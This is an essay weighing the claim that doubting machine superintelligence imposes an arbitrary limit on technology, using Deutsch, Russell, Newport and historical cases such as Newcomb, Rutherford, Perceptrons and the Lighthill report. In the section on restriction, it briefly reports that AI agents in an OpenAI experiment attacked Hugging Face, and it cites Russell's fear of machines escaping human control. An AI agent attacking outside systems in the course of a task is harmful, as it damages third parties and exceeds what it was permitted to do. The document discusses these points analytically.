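1. People can achieve anything that the laws of nature do not forbid, given enough knowledge.
2. The laws of nature do not forbid machines that far exceed human intelligence.
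3. So people can build such machines, given enough knowledge.
4. Anyone who denies this sets a limit that nature does not set.
5. So anyone who doubts machine superintelligence puts an arbitrary limit on technology.

The first three lines are mostly sound if one reads "can" carefully. The argument goes wrong in the last two, where "denies" becomes "doubts" and describing a limit becomes setting one.

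### Deutsch's principle

The argument starts from the physicist David Deutsch's claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that every conceivable physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. Stars form from hydrogen without anyone knowing anything, but raw materials become a radio telescope only when someone knows how to build one.

Deutsch argues that, given the right knowledge, technology can achieve any transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid. Suppose that technology could never achieve some transformation, no matter what people learned. That would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. The laws of nature would therefore forbid the transformation.

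The argument assumes that every regularity has an explanation, which is a philosophical commitment and not a discovery. Someone who thinks some facts have no explanation can reject this assumption, though scientists generally work as if it were true.

A more common complaint is that the principle is empty, since it seems to claim only that people can do whatever they know how to do. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* answers that the principle denies the existence of any permanent barrier except the laws of nature. Deutsch (2007), in *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, made the same point by denying that physics contains any "anthropocentric spite" that would stop human improvement at a certain point. This claim has content because it contradicts the view that some useful knowledge will always be out of human reach.

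Deutsch (2012) later tried to make the idea exact in *Constructor Theory*, which proposes restating physics in terms of which transformations can be caused and which cannot. A *task* is a set of permitted starting states, each paired with a permitted result. A *constructor* is anything that can bring about the result and remain able to do so again, as a catalyst or a factory roughly does. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to do so.

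The physicist Chiara Marletto, who works with Deutsch, explains in *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) that a task that is possible in this sense may never happen, because nobody may ever build a constructor for it and supply the right materials. Something can also happen without being a possible task. Dice players sometimes roll a seven, but "roll a seven" is not a possible task because nobody playing by the rules can do it reliably. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) adds that a task does not specify how long a constructor would take to perform it.

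The version of the principle in Deutsch's book lets a person include a deadline and a budget in the description of the transformation, so one could ask whether physics permits people to build a superintelligence by 2036 for a trillion dollars. But a "yes" would mean only that they could do it if they had the right knowledge, and the principle doesn't specify when they would acquire it. Deutsch considers a simple fusion reactor only "a matter of knowing how", though one is still beyond present technology.

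Line 3 of the argument is therefore much weaker than it sounds. It supports the *possible* claim in the chain behind the singularity, but not the *can* or *will* claims.

### Deutsch's own doubt

Deutsch also argued for part of the second premise, in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. He thought that the field of AGI had made no progress in six decades, but that AGI must be possible because computation is universal. With enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate, to any desired precision, anything that the laws of physics require physical objects to do. Brains are physical objects, so a program could do what they do. Like Chalmers's emulation argument, this argument extends only to human-level intelligence.

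Deutsch himself has doubts about minds beyond that level. The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch rejects this in a reply quoted at length in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. If people lack only speed and memory, he argues, they can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If the claim is that people could never understand the matter even with such help, he considers it an appeal to the supernatural. In his view, a machine could think faster and remember more than a person, but it couldn't understand anything that people are in principle unable to understand.

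Several people in the discussion objected to Deutsch's claim. One argued that a large enough difference in memory becomes a difference in kind, because it restricts which theories a mind can hold. Another pointed out that people could not tell whether they were universal explainers, since they would not notice ideas they could not think of. A third observed that someone can carry out every step of a calculation in a notebook without understanding the result. These are good objections, and they make the claim look more like a conjecture than a theorem.

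The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem, since many fast copies of a good physicist could outperform any human team even if each copy understood only what the original could. But Deutsch, who supplied the argument's main principle, also believes that nature rules out one sort of superintelligence. It would be strange to call this an arbitrary limit on technology, because it is a claim about what minds and the world are like, and anyone who thinks it false has to address his reasons for it.

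Other doubters should be treated the same way. Idle Words' 2016 talk *Superintelligence* grants that minds smarter than ours may be possible, but says nobody knows how to find out whether the smartest possible mind would be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. Landgrebe and Smith think they have found a mathematical limit. Their argument has serious gaps, but describing the limit as one that "nature does not set" assumes without argument that they are wrong.

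The lack of a known law against superintelligence is a fair reason to raise one's estimate that it is possible, but it does not justify certainty, because an undiscovered law could still forbid it. In 1890, no physicist could have named the law that forbids faster-than-light travel, because Einstein had not yet published special relativity. Doubters can therefore remain unsure even if they cannot meet a believer's demand to name a law that forbids superintelligence.

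### A limit described and a limit imposed

Line 4 of the argument uses the verb "sets" both for imposing a limit and for describing one. A government imposes the speed limit on a motorway, while physicists only describe the speed of light. They can be wrong about it, but their beliefs don't slow anything down.

Knowing that something is impossible can help engineers. Under the second law of thermodynamics, a heat engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 550 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, that is 1 − 303/823, or about 63%. Engineers who accepted this limit kept building engines, and they learned that hotter steam was worth pursuing and that no arrangement of pistons would exceed the limit.

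Deutsch makes a similar point about perpetual motion. An inventor might be told, correctly, that a machine won't run because one axle exerts too little torque on a wheel, and then spend years improving the axle. Understanding that the machine would violate a conservation law would save the inventor those years.

The same thing happened in computer science. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Programmers still wrote tools that prove many particular programs will stop, and these tools report "don't know" for the rest.

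Doubt based on a false description, however, can slow technology down, and there are historical cases to examine. If funders wrongly believe that something is impossible, they may stop paying for it, and talented students may choose another field. Because doubt works through people's decisions, its effect depends on who holds it and how much money or authority they control. Wrongly believing that something is easy also does damage, because money and students go into a method that cannot work. Better evidence is the sensible remedy for both mistakes, since a general rule against doubting would protect people only from the first.

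### Clarke, Turing and Russell

In *Profiles of the Future*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) blames many failed predictions of impossibility on weaknesses in the people who made them. He separates a "failure of nerve" from a "failure of imagination". People whose nerve fails have the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. Clarke gives the example of the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible after others had published all the basic facts of aeronautics.

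Forecasters whose imagination fails cannot conceive of what is still to be discovered or what an invention will do. In an article from about 1970, Clarke wrote that the chief engineer of the British post office told a parliamentary commission that the Americans needed the telephone but the British did not, because "we have plenty of messenger boys". The engineer was wrong about what people would use telephones for, but he never claimed that they could not work, so his mistake is a poor model for the belief that a machine cannot exist.

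Clarke himself made the opposite mistake. In the same article, he wrote that ultra-intelligent machines were certain to come, probably by 2001. He also thought that people could breed much cleverer apes within a few decades, and that these might be doing the housework by then. He had plenty of nerve and imagination, but his dates were still unreliable.

"Failure of nerve" is also hard to identify in advance. It applies only if the known facts already lead to the conclusion being rejected, which is far easier to see after someone has succeeded. The charge may well fit someone who accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism and that computers can emulate such mechanisms, but insists without giving a reason that human-level AI is impossible. Doubting that engineers will find the right method this century is different, because it does not require rejecting any known fact.

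Alan Turing described a less flattering motive for doubt in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. Supporters of what he called the "heads in the sand" objection think the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so they "hope and believe" that machines cannot think. Turing thought this argument too weak to need refuting and suggested consolation instead. He traced it to people's wish to feel superior to the rest of creation, and expected it to be strong among intellectuals because they value thinking more highly than others do.

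This is a fair criticism of anyone who disbelieves in superintelligence *because* it would be terrible. But people who dread it can also have independent reasons to doubt it, and those reasons still need an answer. Wishful thinking can also lead people to believe in superintelligence. Someone who hopes it will cure ageing has a motive to believe that it will come in time.

Turing made another criticism in the paper that is more useful than his remark about heads in the sand, because doubters can check it. People have seen thousands of machines, each built for a narrow purpose and useless for any other, and they naturally conclude that machines have to be like that. He thought that many of these limitations came from the very small storage capacity of most machines. If so, the machines people had seen were weak evidence about machines with far more storage.

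The computer scientist Stuart Russell aimed his version of the charge at his own colleagues. His October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, objected to a major report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University. The report had declared that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell found it odd that researchers would defend their field by announcing that it would never reach its goals. He compared them to leading cancer biologists who revealed that they had always known there would never be a cure. He asked what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain, and wrote that "we cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity". He suspected that the researchers' real motive was tribal loyalty.

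Russell is right that the sentence needed an argument, and he says the report gave none. But he reads the sentence as a claim that superhuman AI is impossible, when the word "probably" makes it closer to strong doubt than to denial.

Russell's remark about ingenuity is also easy to misread. He complains that researchers who deny that superhuman machines are possible use the denial as an excuse not to prepare for a disaster. He never claims that their doubt limits what others can build. If anything, he fears that others will build such machines while the people best placed to make them safe are not paying attention. So a believer who borrows his phrase to argue that doubters should get out of the way is using it against his purpose.

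### Which beliefs contradict each other

One version of the charge against doubters does catch a real inconsistency. Consider three beliefs:

- *No limits but physics*: whatever physics permits, people can achieve given the right knowledge.
- *Permitted*: physics permits machine superintelligence.
- *Never possible*: people could not build machine superintelligence, whatever they learned.

Nobody can consistently hold all three claims, though any two are compatible. For example, it is inconsistent to believe that technology is limitless, that the brain is just matter and better arrangements of matter are possible, and that machines can never surpass people. Landgrebe and Smith avoid the contradiction by rejecting *permitted*. Someone else might reject *no limits but physics* by arguing that human knowledge is limited.

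The contradiction disappears if we replace *never possible* with "nobody will ever build it". Physics surely permits a pyramid at the South Pole twice the height of the one at Giza, but almost certainly no one will ever build it. People might likewise fail to build superintelligence because they never find the method, lose interest, forbid it or die out first. All of these are consistent with physics being the only limit on technology.

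The same reasoning gives people who merely doubt that superintelligence is possible some reason to reconsider. Suppose someone is sure of *no limits but physics* and gives a 30% probability to *never possible*. On that view, only a law of nature could make superintelligence unachievable, so they must also give a 30% probability to the laws of nature forbidding it. It is then reasonable to ask what kind of law that might be, and to expect a lower figure if they have no idea. But this applies only to doubts about whether superintelligence is possible. Someone could be 95% sure that it is and still think there is only a 10% chance that anyone will build it this century.

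Outright denial is harder to defend, and some of its proponents seem unsure of it. In *AI and the Singularity*, Logan and Braga (2020) write that AI "by itself will never entirely replace human intelligence". As support, they describe how one gravitational-wave detector picked up a signal from two merging neutron stars, while automated software discarded the matching signal at another because of a glitch. Reed Essick, a scientist, found the discarded signal by going through the data by hand. This is good evidence that people should have been checking the software, but it can't support "never", since a better program might have caught the signal. Logan and Braga also state in the same editorial that "no conclusion can be reached" about the singularity because AI is in its infancy, which is hard to reconcile with a claim about what AI will never do.

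A person can also doubt superintelligence without making any claim about what nature allows. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* objects, as Kelly does, to ranking minds on a single scale. It adds that without such a scale, "intelligence grows exponentially" has no clear meaning, because there is no single quantity to plot. Machines could still outdo people in every way that matters, and finding a prediction too vague to believe puts no limit on what engineers can build.

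### Doubting superintelligence and restricting AI

People limit technology through rules or decisions, and a person's beliefs about superintelligence do not determine which rules that person will support. Russell and Deutsch both think that machines can match human intelligence, but they disagree about restricting them. Among doubters, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport wants somebody to intervene in the leading laboratories, while the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", oppose central control of it.

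| | Favours restriction | Opposes restriction |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes machines can match or exceed people** | Russell: the machines may escape human control | Deutsch: an AGI would be a person, and constraining its thought would be slavery |
| **Doubts machine superintelligence** | Newport: the pursuit of it already causes harm | Narayanan and Kapoor: central control would concentrate power and weaken society's defences |

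In the Handelsblatt interview *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell explained that an open letter on the subject asked for AGI to come only once it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. He said the letter was not meant as a call for a ban. He would require companies to prove that their systems are safe and useful, though he admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane. In *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, an interview with Faggella, he argued that governments must set enforceable red lines.

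Deutsch fits his place in the table less neatly. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), a summary of one of his talks, lists the claims that AGI is inevitable but very hard, that there is no sign that it is imminent, and that "trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery". He objects to constraints on the minds themselves. Someone could share that objection and still want governments to license the laboratories that create such minds, perhaps even to protect the minds.

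Newport published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026, the day after several employees of the AI company Anthropic wrote that the systems they were building might kill billions of people. He replies that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines and that "we don't even know if they're possible". He also forecasts that one method, simply scaling up language models, will not be nearly enough, but he offers no evidence for this in the piece.

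He nevertheless advocates intervention. During the summer, AI agents in an OpenAI experiment had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport compares the experiment to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a public motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest. He thinks the laboratories took such risks because they believed they were racing toward superintelligence. He expects more cyber mayhem of this kind, but not extinction. He says he does not want to abandon AI research, since many impressive AI systems have little to do with language models. His case for restriction depends on harms that had already happened, so it would be just as strong if superintelligence were certainly impossible.

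Narayanan and Kapoor have similar doubts but favour a different policy. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, and they think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters. In their view, defending against superintelligence would mean uniting against a common enemy and placing AI under central control. They worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or exploitation. They want society to become more resilient to those dangers, which often means making powerful AI more widely available. They still favour sector-specific regulation where an arms race develops.

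Doubters can also support precautions against superintelligence itself, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that someone gives superintelligence a 2% chance of arriving and thinks that it would cause a loss of 1,000 units if it did. A precaution that halves the chance is worth at most

0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 units.

This doubter should support the precaution if it costs 6 units but not if it costs 15. Someone who puts the chance at 50% would pay up to 250 units for the same precaution. But if that believer thinks the available precautions would remove only one hundredth of the risk, those precautions are worth just 5 units, less than the doubter would pay for the effective one. Doubt lowers the price worth paying for a precaution, but only a probability of zero lowers it to zero. Most households insure against fire, even though their chance of having one in a given year is much lower than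 2%.

The calculation leaves out the benefits a precaution may delay, such as new medicines. A doubter who thinks superintelligence unlikely will give little weight to its promised benefits but may value those of ordinary AI highly, and so may prefer narrow rules that leave ordinary AI alone. The calculation also becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous, because anyone can then justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough disaster.

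The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that when to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as on how far away the danger is. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to work on a solution. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely can still accept this reasoning, though an asteroid on a known course is a much more certain threat.

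Restricting a technology doesn't always limit it in the long run. Russell argues that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely curtailed nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. Costs and slower growth in demand contributed to that decline, so he probably overstates the role of the accidents. Still, stricter safety rules at Chernobyl might have left the world with more reactors.

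### Whose interests doubt and belief serve

According to the self-imposed-limit argument, doubting machine intelligence holds technology back. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, worried in 2018 that companies might instead use doubt to prevent limits on technology. In his paper, which Logan and Braga reprint in their collection, he distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which seeks a better understanding, from politicised skepticism, which seeks some other result. His model for the second kind is the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, cigarette companies promoted the idea that the science linking smoking to cancer was unsettled, so that governments would not regulate them. An AI company could similarly spread doubt about superintelligence to avoid rules that threatened its profits.

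At the time, Baum found only hints that people were promoting doubt about superintelligence to serve their own interests. Some AI academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding after earlier promises failed. A few public intellectuals and company heads had also dismissed the idea, in his view sometimes on poor reasoning. But he knew of no advertising campaigns, and a survey of 45 projects working toward AGI had found only two that dismissed concerns about its risks. He thought a campaign could be unusually effective because the experts on the danger are often the people building the technology, and because experiments can't easily settle the uncertainty.

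He took no side on whether the skeptics were right. That was sensible, because a motive for making a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. The medical evidence refuted the tobacco companies, and it would have done so even if they had sincerely believed in their product.

Others make the opposite accusation, that belief in superintelligence serves the people who claim to be building it. Noema's *The politics of superintelligence* (2025) argues that stories about superintelligence are deliberately used for political ends. It complains that political energy goes to speculative future systems, citing Britain's AI Security Institute and the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers risks from large general-purpose models. One can check where attention goes by looking at what regulators spend their time on, but it is harder to establish that anyone intended this result. Rules for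 future systems also still impose duties on the companies that build them. Baum had similarly suggested that companies might voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

Newport thinks money may be a motive too, since OpenAI was interested in selling shares to the public and a good result on a hacking test might have helped. But his sources connected to the companies have increasingly persuaded him that sincere belief drives a lot of the companies' more irresponsible behaviour. If he is right, exposing financial motives would not be enough. Critics would also have to persuade the believers that their forecast is wrong or does not excuse the risks.

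## What happened when experts doubted a technology

Clarke and Russell both support their warnings with stories of eminent scientists who dismissed an invention shortly before somebody made it. People use such stories to argue that confident denials usually turn out wrong and that doubt holds technology back. The two most famous stories, about aeroplanes and atomic energy, are mainly evidence about the accuracy of denials, because neither scientist could have stopped the work. AI offers better evidence about the effects of doubt, because its early critics had influence over the people who funded research.

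### Newcomb on flying machines

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in September 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb expected readers to accuse him of "setting limits to the powers of invention" if he simply said no. He instead made his denial conditional, writing that a machine that could carry even one man would require "the discovery of some new metal or some new force".

Newcomb's main argument was about scale. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its wing area quadruples but its weight increases eightfold, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. He concluded that the smallest machines had the best chance, and that the first successful one would be built by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect.

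Newcomb's arithmetic is right, but it shows only that larger machines are harder to fly, not that a machine large enough to carry a person couldn't fly. Lift increases with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast if its engine is powerful enough. Whether a large machine could do this depended on how much power engineers could get from a light engine, and Newcomb gave no figures for that. There was also already evidence against him, because Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown a steam-powered model for about a kilometre in 1896.

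In October 1903 Newcomb raised another difficulty. He argued that speed alone keeps an aeroplane in the air, and asked of the flyer, "how is he ever going to stop?" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). Otto Lilienthal had answered this in the 1890s by landing gliders some two thousand times. But according to Today in Science History, Newcomb wrote in the same article that the twentieth century would quite likely find natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than any bird.

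The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later, using spruce, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. They needed no new metal or force, so Newcomb's conditional claim was false, though he had never said that flight was impossible for all time. His doubt doesn't seem to have delayed them, since they paid for their experiments out of their bicycle business and didn't need his approval.

### Rutherford and Szilard

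In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, warned a scientific meeting that hopes of getting power from atomic transmutations were "the merest moonshine", *Nature* reported. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, argues that the remark was reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing a new accelerator that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used to split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed. The machine therefore used much more energy than it produced, and nobody has ever built a power station that works this way.

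Rutherford knew how much energy the nucleus held. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that someone might release it before people had learned to live in peace. His doubts also went back at least ten years. *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report, describes him as doubtful that anyone could harness the atom to do the world's work.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was annoyed when he read about the speech in *The Times*. He later said that he thought of a different method soon afterwards, while crossing a street. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered a year earlier in Rutherford's laboratory, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would keep itself going without an accelerator. Those two neutrons could release four, and the four could release eight.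 After 80 rounds there would be 2^80 neutrons, or about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard's idea for a chain reaction took years to realize, though people sometimes tell the story as if it happened overnight. When he applied for a patent in 1934, he knew of no element that would sustain the reaction, and he spent years looking among the wrong ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, in Chicago, four years later. Rutherford was therefore right about the method available to him, but within a decade he was proved wrong about atomic power in general. If his doubt affected the work at all, it did so by provoking Szilard to start it.

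### *Perceptrons*

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had more influence over the work they criticised, as leading figures in a rival branch of AI. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) was about the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Its trainer adjusts the weights until the answers are right.

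Minsky and Papert proved that no amount of training would teach such machines certain tasks. The best-known example is "exclusive or", which means answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, the machine would have to satisfy four conditions:

- both inputs off, answer "no": 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on, answer "yes": w₁ > θ
- only the second on, answer "yes": w₂ > θ
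- both on, answer "no": w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition.

The proof is correct, but it covers only one layer of adjustable weights. A second layer makes the task easy. One unit detects "at least one on", another detects "both on", and the output subtracts the second from the first. Nobody at the time had a good way to train networks of several layers, and Minsky and Papert judged, without a proof, that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile". They were wrong, and most of today's AI depends on backpropagation, an efficient method of training such networks that other researchers popularised in 1986.

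According to the standard account, Minsky and Papert's book ended most funding for neural networks. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a leading textbook as saying that funding soon dwindled to almost nothing. The sociologist Olazaran (1996) questions the standard account in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*. In the official version, Minsky and Papert had shown that progress in neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran argues that this reading became official because researchers in symbolic AI, who wrote rules for manipulating symbols, were gaining control of the field's money and authority.

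The dates are also a reason not to give the book all the credit or blame. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) describes separately how the controversy ended for each of the three main American groups. Two of them, at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute, had largely moved to other work before 1969, after struggling to train networks of several layers. Rosenblatt died in 1971. Papert (1988) later mocked the standard version as a "romantic story" that resembled a fairy tale and gave him a part.

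Hardware may have held back neural networks more than experts' doubts did. A commenter on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that useful networks need so many parallel connections that they would have been impractical on the chips of the time. *Perceptrons* probably did discourage some funders and students. But even if all of them had stayed, they would have lacked a good training method at first and fast enough computers for much longer.

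### The Lighthill report

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, to assess AI research. The computer scientist McCarthy pointed out in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Lighthill billed the council for 39 days of work. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from four other scientists, including Donald Michie, whose laboratory at Edinburgh had the most to lose.

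Lighthill approved of using computers to automate factories and study the brain. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that he was much more dismissive of "pure" AI research. His main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at every step, there are 10^n possible plans of n steps, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. This limited programs that searched blindly, but left open whether better programs could ignore most of the choices.

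One history that Muehlhauser cites reports that the British government used Lighthill's survey as its basis for ending support for AI at all but two universities. But officials may have made that decision before Lighthill raised his doubts. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that the council had steered the apparently independent report from the start. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If Haigh is right, Lighthill gave officials arguments for cuts they already wanted to make. Lighthill, who was hardly a neutral judge, claimed in 1982 that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

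It is even less clear that he caused cuts abroad. American military funding for AI tightened at about the same time, but Congress had its own reason. After Vietnam, many members thought the armed forces had too much power over university research, and in 1973 Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use. Haigh also found that the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members when the report came out to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership is a poor measure of funding, and the elite laboratories may well have suffered, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of the field.

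Machine translation is a clearer example. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine translation of general scientific text existed and that "none is in immediate prospect". According to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. The committee was right about the near future, and its doubt apparently stopped the work. Nobody knows whether continued funding would have brought good translation software much sooner, since today's programs rely on neural networks and on quantities of text that researchers didn't have in 1966.

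Too much confidence can also lead to cuts. In a sequel in Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates the real "AI winter" to the collapse of a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Governments and companies had invested heavily in them in the 1980s, and when the boom ended the field went into a slump that he says lasted two decades.

### Confident predictions that failed

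Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match forty years later. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this prediction, because Simon added that humans would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as face-to-face service. But comparative advantage is about who does which job most profitably. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still leave the typing to him. So Simon's addition softens his forecast about employment, but not his claim about what machines would be able to do, which failed.

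Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" people would have substantially solved the problem of creating AI. He is more famous for a 1970 quotation in *Life* magazine, in which he supposedly predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years." He denied having said it, and another scientist who had helped with the article complained of imaginary quotations. The journalist also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, so the quotation shouldn't count against Minsky. I. J. Good kept revising his own prediction. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

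The researchers people quote were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The first two groups, more than half the sample, were wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued in the 1960s that the methods of the time would not produce human-level AI. Muehlhauser guesses that he himself would have found this argument persuasive, but says he can't be sure.

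Physicists made the same sort of mistake about fusion power. Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, predicted in 1955 that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put into it, though the lasers had drawn about a hundred times that much from the grid. Some fusion forecasts assumed budgets that governments never provided, so lack of money explains part of the delay. Bhabha was still wrong about how long the work would take, though it may yet succeed as he expected.

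### Armstrong and Sotala's count

Individual stories can't show how accurate AI forecasts are in general. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range and the stated year if it gave a 50% chance. The paper then compares how far ahead the predicted dates were.

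They reported that 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts were no better than amateurs or the failed forecasters of the past, and that people should be much less certain about any date. They also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The theory failed because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

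The comparison with amateurs rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, which included "expert authority" as an option. Several forecasters, including Good and Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was wrong.

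Armstrong regrouped the data by profession and found that 54% of people working specifically on AGI had predicted it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people outside both fields and futurism. Some of these groups were tiny. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut the list from 95 entries to 65, mostly by removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. In that version, predictions made after 2000 had a median date of 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. Forecasts therefore differed by profession, but these data don't show which profession forecasts better.

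The forecasts' similarity to past failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. By 2012 a forecast could have failed only if its date had already passed, which excluded almost all long-range forecasts. The remaining evidence is that forecasters disagree widely and tend to choose dates about twenty years away. Both are good reasons to distrust a precise date, but neither shows that AI won't arrive.

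### Why the famous mistakes mislead

Newcomb gave an example of scientists who correctly doubted a technology. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky, and scientists who called the attempt absurd were ridiculed. They were right, but almost nobody remembers this, because nobody collects quotations from people whose doubts proved correct.

This makes lists of wrong denials very misleading. Suppose that experts issue 1,000 confident denials and 100 prove wrong. If writers remember half of the wrong ones but only one in a hundred of the right ones, their lists will contain 50 wrong denials and 9 right ones. A reader would conclude that such denials fail 85% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a fair sample for working out the real ones. Denials that say "never" also skew the record, because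 a single working machine proves them wrong but they can't be confirmed however much time passes.

Published AI forecasts are biased in the other direction, toward early dates. AI Impacts (2015) explains that people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and that optimists are more likely to join the field. Careless recording adds to the bias. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the database of predictions included only Kurzweil's side. By comparing public statements with surveys, AI Impacts estimated that such effects make the median predicted date too early by less than a decade.

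Newcomb also objected to the reply "we have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". Although he was wrong about aeroplanes, this objection was right, because successful inventions are a selected group too.

### Doubt as a cause and as a forecast

Doubt seems to have slowed research only where it reached funders and the researchers had few other sponsors. This fits Haigh's explanation that early AI was so exposed because a few laboratories did most of the work, their computers were expensive, and they had little to sell. Even then, researchers carried on elsewhere or returned to the idea later, as they did with neural networks in the 1980s. These cases support the claim that doubt can delay a technology by some years. They can't show that doubt never ends work on one permanently, because if funders had done that to a good idea, no later success would have revealed their mistake.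 They also provide little evidence about technologies that people gave up despite knowing they would work.

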